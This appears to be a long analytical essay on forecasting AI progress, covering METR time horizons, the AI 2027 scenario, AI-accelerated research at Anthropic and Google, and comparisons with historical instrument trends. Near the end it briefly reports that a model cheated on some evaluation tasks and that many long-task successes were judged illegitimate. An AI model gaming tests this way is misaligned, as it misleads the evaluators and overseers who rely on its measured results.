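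Part of the difference lies in the tests themselves. A score can't go above 100%, and flawed questions can put the real ceiling lower. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% to 42% across widely used tests. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, OpenAI said in February that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automated checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct repairs. The checks were also too lenient, since according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed.

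### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes, roughly month by month, how AI might take over AI research during 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that, overall, progress ran at about 0.65 times the predicted pace, so a predicted year of progress took about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised this estimate to about 0.75.

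AI 2027's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI 2027's forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as on its published curve, which contained an error.

Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast in a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who didn't check the forecast's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is not an independent judge.

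The group's dates have moved back and forth. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after a faster estimate of the time-horizon trend, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Many others changed their minds in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that view two months later.

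### AI research done by AI

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, that it had met the goal by its own measurements. Like the $1,000 genome, this was a target that the forecaster was working to reach. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

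OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, found that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of jobs writing inference code.

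OpenAI's figures imply a shorter time horizon than METR's. An agent that completes just under half of its two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, whereas an older model had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier. The two aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over and OpenAI estimated their lengths. But the gap is at least two doublings, and it fits METR's observation that agents do worse on messy work. A date for automated research read straight off METR's curve is therefore likely to be too early.

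The evidence that changed most forecasts in late 2026 came from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises them. On METR's index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, but different assumptions about how hard the tests are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute didn't explain the speed-up, though the public version of its findings leaves out the evidence for this. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself.

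Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into new forecasts five days later. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026, and that forecast was under three months old. They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than do without it. They reached the date by extending several different lines:

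| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Skill at choosing experiments, rising in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, rising exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July to December 2027 |
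| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of the lines extend about a year of recent data from one or two companies, and the earliest date depends on METR's figure of 1.9. If the true figure is near 1.1, there is hardly any speed-up to extrapolate. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not settle why their model had been wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects outside reactions, which range from the researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of very rapid progress within a year to scepticism from many others.

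Google DeepMind's figures from the previous month are quite different. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it. Decrypt reported in October that the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

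The two companies may simply differ in how much their researchers rely on AI, and their indexes combine different tests. But Google DeepMind's own account has also shifted. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and linked it to faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A company can release models more often without its index rising faster, so the October figures and his remark could both be right.

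## What the instrument record implies for AI scaling curves

The record of AI extrapolations covers less than a decade, which is too short to show how long such trends usually last. Several people have therefore looked at older technologies for a base rate.

### Older technologies as a guide to AI

AI Impacts compiled its history of sudden jumps to help people reason about abrupt progress in AI (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Jumps worth more than a century of progress were rare, occurring at a rate of about 2% per trend in 20 years. One of the largest was in explosives. Chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and then in 1945 nuclear weapons arrived at about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Grace lists four features that might explain the jump: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, enormous spending, the late realisation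 that a bomb was possible, and a chain reaction that starts only above a critical mass.

People disagree about whether AI shares these features. In a published exchange in 2021, Paul Christiano expected smooth progress, because when many people are trying to improve something, they find the easy gains early. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might work differently from the weaker systems before it, in which case trends in those systems would predict its progress poorly.

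In its 2022 projection, Epoch AI used an older trend, Moore's law, to estimate the slower rate at which AI compute would grow after its fast growth ended. It considered that law so well established that it averaged its own estimate of the pre-2010 growth rate with the standard 20-month doubling time. The projection that reaches the median of Ajeya Cotra's six, mostly brain-based, compute thresholds in 2046 passes the lowest in August 2030 and the highest in May 2072. Those last two dates are 42 years apart, twice the range that uncertainty about the compute trend gives for the date of reaching the median threshold.

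Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's method because the brain's use of computation may reveal little about a machine built on other principles. Physicists didn't have this problem with LIGO, since the theory that described gravitational waves also gave their strength. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, still thinks forecasters need some first-principles reasoning of this kind, for example about how much training data exists for a task and how expensive it is to check an AI's answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that extrapolation alone is weak because it assumes continuity and because nobody knows how measurable quantities such as loss relate to general intelligence.

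### Each AI curve and its closest instrument

| AI curve | Closest instrument trend | What they share | What happened to the instrument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Accelerator energy, telescope diameter | Larger budgets bought much of the growth | Accelerators fell off their line; telescopes stayed near theirs |
| Price of compute | Cost of sequencing a genome | A few sellers set the price of each new machine | The cost fell in bursts, with long plateaus |
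| Time horizon | Neurons recorded at once | A record whose value depends on the method | Growth continued, but estimates of its pace differ twofold |
| Error on a scaling law | Sensitivity of physics detectors | A formula predicts the metric well | LIGO found its waves; dark matter detectors have found nothing conclusive |

For training compute, the comparison shows what would happen if budgets stopped growing. Chips would still give 49% more performance per dollar each year, so compute would double every 21 months instead of every 5.2. That happens to be the rate before 2010. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) extends this to AI's abilities by assuming that the time horizon's growth rate rises and falls in proportion to that of compute:

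future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth

By this formula, a time horizon that now doubles every 131 days would double about every 17 months if spending per training run stayed flat. The formula is a strong assumption, and the paper's estimate of the ratio uses only OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI's estimate of the price of compute starts in 2023, so it covers a shorter period than the sequencing cost data that Quackenbush extrapolated in 2011. A few companies, above all Nvidia, sell most AI chips, so a plateau in the price could come from slower improvement in the chips or from higher seller margins, as it could with Illumina's sequencing machines.

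The time horizon has the same weakness as the neuron count, and its effect has now been measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

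A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day rate, so an error of that size hardly affects a long forecast. The choice of starting year matters far more, since it alone changes METR's doubling time by more than a factor of two. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which METR's public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

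Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor doesn't always take the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from which AIs had solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with the time people needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely changed. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty might level off again, or rise steeply, among longer tasks.

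Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no scale for AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Telescope diameter does not have this problem, and neither does neuron count once laboratories agree on how to sort spikes.

Scaling laws resemble detector physics only in that developers can predict a large model's loss from small ones, much as LIGO's designers could predict its noise. LIGO's designers could also convert noise into distance, and distance into a number of detections. Scaling laws lack that second step, so they are more like the search for WIMPs, in which physicists accurately forecast the sensitivity of their detectors but not a discovery. Unlike those detectors, which have found nothing, larger AI models have kept gaining new abilities. That is a reason to expect more abilities from more compute, but it doesn't show when any particular one will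 appear.

### Why the lines might continue

Several instrument trends outlasted the technology that started them. Intel's chip density rose through six waves of technology, accelerators went from cyclotrons to colliders, and neuroscientists moved from wires to silicon probes. AI has already been through one such change. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, reinforcement learning became a second way to use compute to make models more capable, and measured progress sped up.

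Forecasters have also tended to predict that trends will end sooner than they do. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, collects examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a Wharton team fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model's time horizon was far above their forecast. Forecasters can't tell when an exponential trend will end just from knowing that it must.

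For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends a rule called Lindy's law, by which a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that is a years old has this chance of lasting at least s more years:

P = a / (a + s)

If the current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Training compute has grown at its fast rate since 2010, and counting from then gives 11%. The faster growth that began with reasoning models in September 2024 is little more than two years old, and counting from then gives almost 50%.

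Beale applied the same kind of rule to X-ray crystallography and found the resulting range useless. The essay also treats the rule as a last resort and argues for first trying to understand what drives a trend. Its example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have calculated the last engine's limit, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one.

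### Why the lines might bend

The accelerator and fusion trends broke when no government would pay for the next machine, and the airspeed record stopped rising for much the same reason. AI developers depend on growing budgets far more than physicists did. If costs keep rising at the present rate, a $1 billion training run in 2026 will be followed by one costing about $525 billion in 2031. A company could pay that only if it or its investors expected enormous revenue.

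Even if the trends continue, the milestones people care about could come late. The cost of a genome fell below $1,000 long before most of the promised medicine arrived, and faster chemistry didn't make new drugs cheaper. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap between METR's time-horizon measure and work inside AI companies. Because METR's tasks had become too easy, others extended its curve with Epoch AI's index of test scores. This gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to calculate equivalent horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

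Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio is 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. He acknowledges that the index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two, and that staff may hand over some impossible tasks, which would lower the success rate at every length. None of these obviously explains a factor of 33. The gap also widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

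METR's latest tests suggest one cause. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tasks that require judgement. A computer can't check the answers to either. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

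### Where the comparison breaks down

AI trend lines cover much less time than the instrument records. Racine had data on four centuries of telescopes, and Stevenson and Kording had about 60 years of neuron counts. METR's series starts in 2019, and most of its models date from 2023 or later, so its growth rate is far less certain.

AI spending has also risen much faster than spending on any instrument discussed here. The telescope plans of 2003 looked unaffordable because they needed budgets to grow by 32 to 41% a year, while the cost of AI training runs has risen 250% a year. We therefore can't use the instrument record to predict how long investors will fund growth at this rate.

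AI is also funded differently from colliders. Colliders are useful to few people besides particle physicists, so a single vote in Congress could end the SSC. Companies can use the same AI chips to write software, answer customers or look for drugs, and if one use disappoints, the others still bring in revenue. Several companies are competing to build the largest model, so no single decision can stop them all. But they rely on the same chipmakers and often the same investors, and a general loss of confidence could hit them all at once.

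AI's many uses also make it harder to predict a date from a single trend line. Neuroscientists had one definite target, every neuron in a mouse's brain. For AI, a time horizon long enough to help a programmer may be far too short for running a research project.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A bigger telescope doesn't help astronomers build the next one, but a better AI system can help researchers build its successor. A simple model from the economics of growth shows what matters. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, R the research effort and g the yearly growth rate of A:

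g = k · R^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, R rises along with A, and the formula becomes

g = k' · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Otherwise progress slows again, even with AI doing all the work.

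Computer chips offer a partial precedent, because engineers have long used computers to design new chips. Yet the doubling time for chip density stayed roughly constant. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better tools helped, but the problems became harder about as quickly. Those computers only assisted human designers, though, and the question for AI is what happens when computers replace the designers.

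The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's study of Anthropic, which put progress at about twice the earlier pace and attributed most of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In the model above, that would mean β is still small compared with λ.

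Outsiders can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google's figures show no such speed-up. METR couldn't get a useful test from any model, which suggests that R still includes at least one kind of work that AI can't do well.

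In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones.

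The history of sequencing supports their view for fields such as medicine, where doctors, regulators and patients all had to adapt, but supports it less well for AI research. An AI company can reorganise its laboratory without anyone's permission and profits directly from doing so. If institutions delay AI's effects, the delay will probably be shortest in the work that speeds up AI.

### An error band for the time horizon

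Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the likely error in a forecast of the time horizon. By METR's estimates, the record at the end of March in each year from 2019 to 2026 was 2 seconds, 2 seconds, 9 seconds, 36 seconds, 4 minutes, 4 minutes, 1 hour and 12 hours. These eight values give seven yearly changes (m = 7). In natural logarithms, the average change is μ = 1.43, equivalent to a 4.2-fold rise each year, and the standard deviation is K = 1.09.

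Farmer and Lafond's rule of thumb, which links K to the yearly improvement, also gives a K of 1.09, so the time horizon has been about as erratic as an ordinary technology improving at this speed would be.

The expected squared error τ years ahead is

E² = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The forecasts start from 12 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range at one standard deviation | Range at two | Error in the date at one |
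| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 hours | 16 to 160 hours | 5 to 510 hours | 10 months |
| 3 | 5 working months | 2 weeks to 4 years | 10 hours to 39 years | 19 months |
| 10 | 9,000 working years | 45 years to 2 million years | 2.5 months to 400 million years | 45 months |

The one-year forecast is informative, the three-year forecast is vague, and the ten-year forecast is useless as a forecast of the metric. Forecasts of dates are better than forecasts of values because the trend is so steep. For example, the central line reaches tasks of one working month in early 2028, with a standard deviation of about 14 months.

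These ranges are probably too narrow. The squared errors in Farmer and Lafond's back-test were about twice what this formula gives, and estimating K from only seven changes adds about another fifth to the standard deviation. The formula treats METR's estimates as exact, although Metavert gives the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. It also assumes a constant average growth rate, so it doesn't allow for a collapse in spending or for AI that rapidly improves itself.

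Published forecasts have had much narrower ranges than the formula gives. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, three years ahead, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, compared with about 8,000 times for the formula's two-standard-deviation range. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Cotra soon judged this forecast too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Its 20th and 80th percentiles were each a factor of 1.6 from the median, compared with 2.7 under the formula.

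### Signs that a line is about to bend

Funding decisions give the earliest warning that growth will fall behind its trend. After Congress cancelled the SSC in 1993, physicists knew that the collider energy record would lag its trend for years, regardless of progress in the laboratory. Large data centres take so long to build that the sites already under construction largely determine the record for computing capacity until the end of 2028. If no company soon announces a larger site than Meta's Hyperion, that record will almost certainly fall behind its trend too.

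Three one-time sources of AI growth are due to run out by about 2027: longer training runs, the leading companies' rising share of the world's AI compute and, according to *METR Time Horizons*, the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. These three limits give forecasters better grounds for predicting a slowdown than the general fact that exponential growth ends.

Yearly gains show a slowdown sooner than records or totals do, as they did for protein structures in 2010. For AI, the comparable figure is the gain in the best score per year, or per tenfold increase in compute. A change in the kind of record people announce can also be a sign of a slowdown. Fusion researchers began celebrating longer-lasting plasmas after the triple product stopped rising, and AI companies might similarly start to emphasise price or speed.

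A bend in the time horizon could also come from METR's test. Metavert counts only five tasks that take people 16 hours or more among the 228 in the January 2026 collection. It also reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of over eight hours to be illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it left them out and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) had already warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to how they were analyzed. A real slowdown should appear in several measures at once, including some that don't rely on programming tasks.

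Trends can also speed up, and Grace's history includes a jump that people could have foreseen. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, but rockets could not carry a weapon across the Atlantic until they had enough range. A rocket with that range also had to be extremely fast, so the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the delivery time from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI agents may be in a similar position. METR finds that they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but companies can't use that speed fully while someone has to check the work. If the 80% horizon on companies' own tasks starts to rise from minutes to hours, AI use could grow much faster than any of the current curves.
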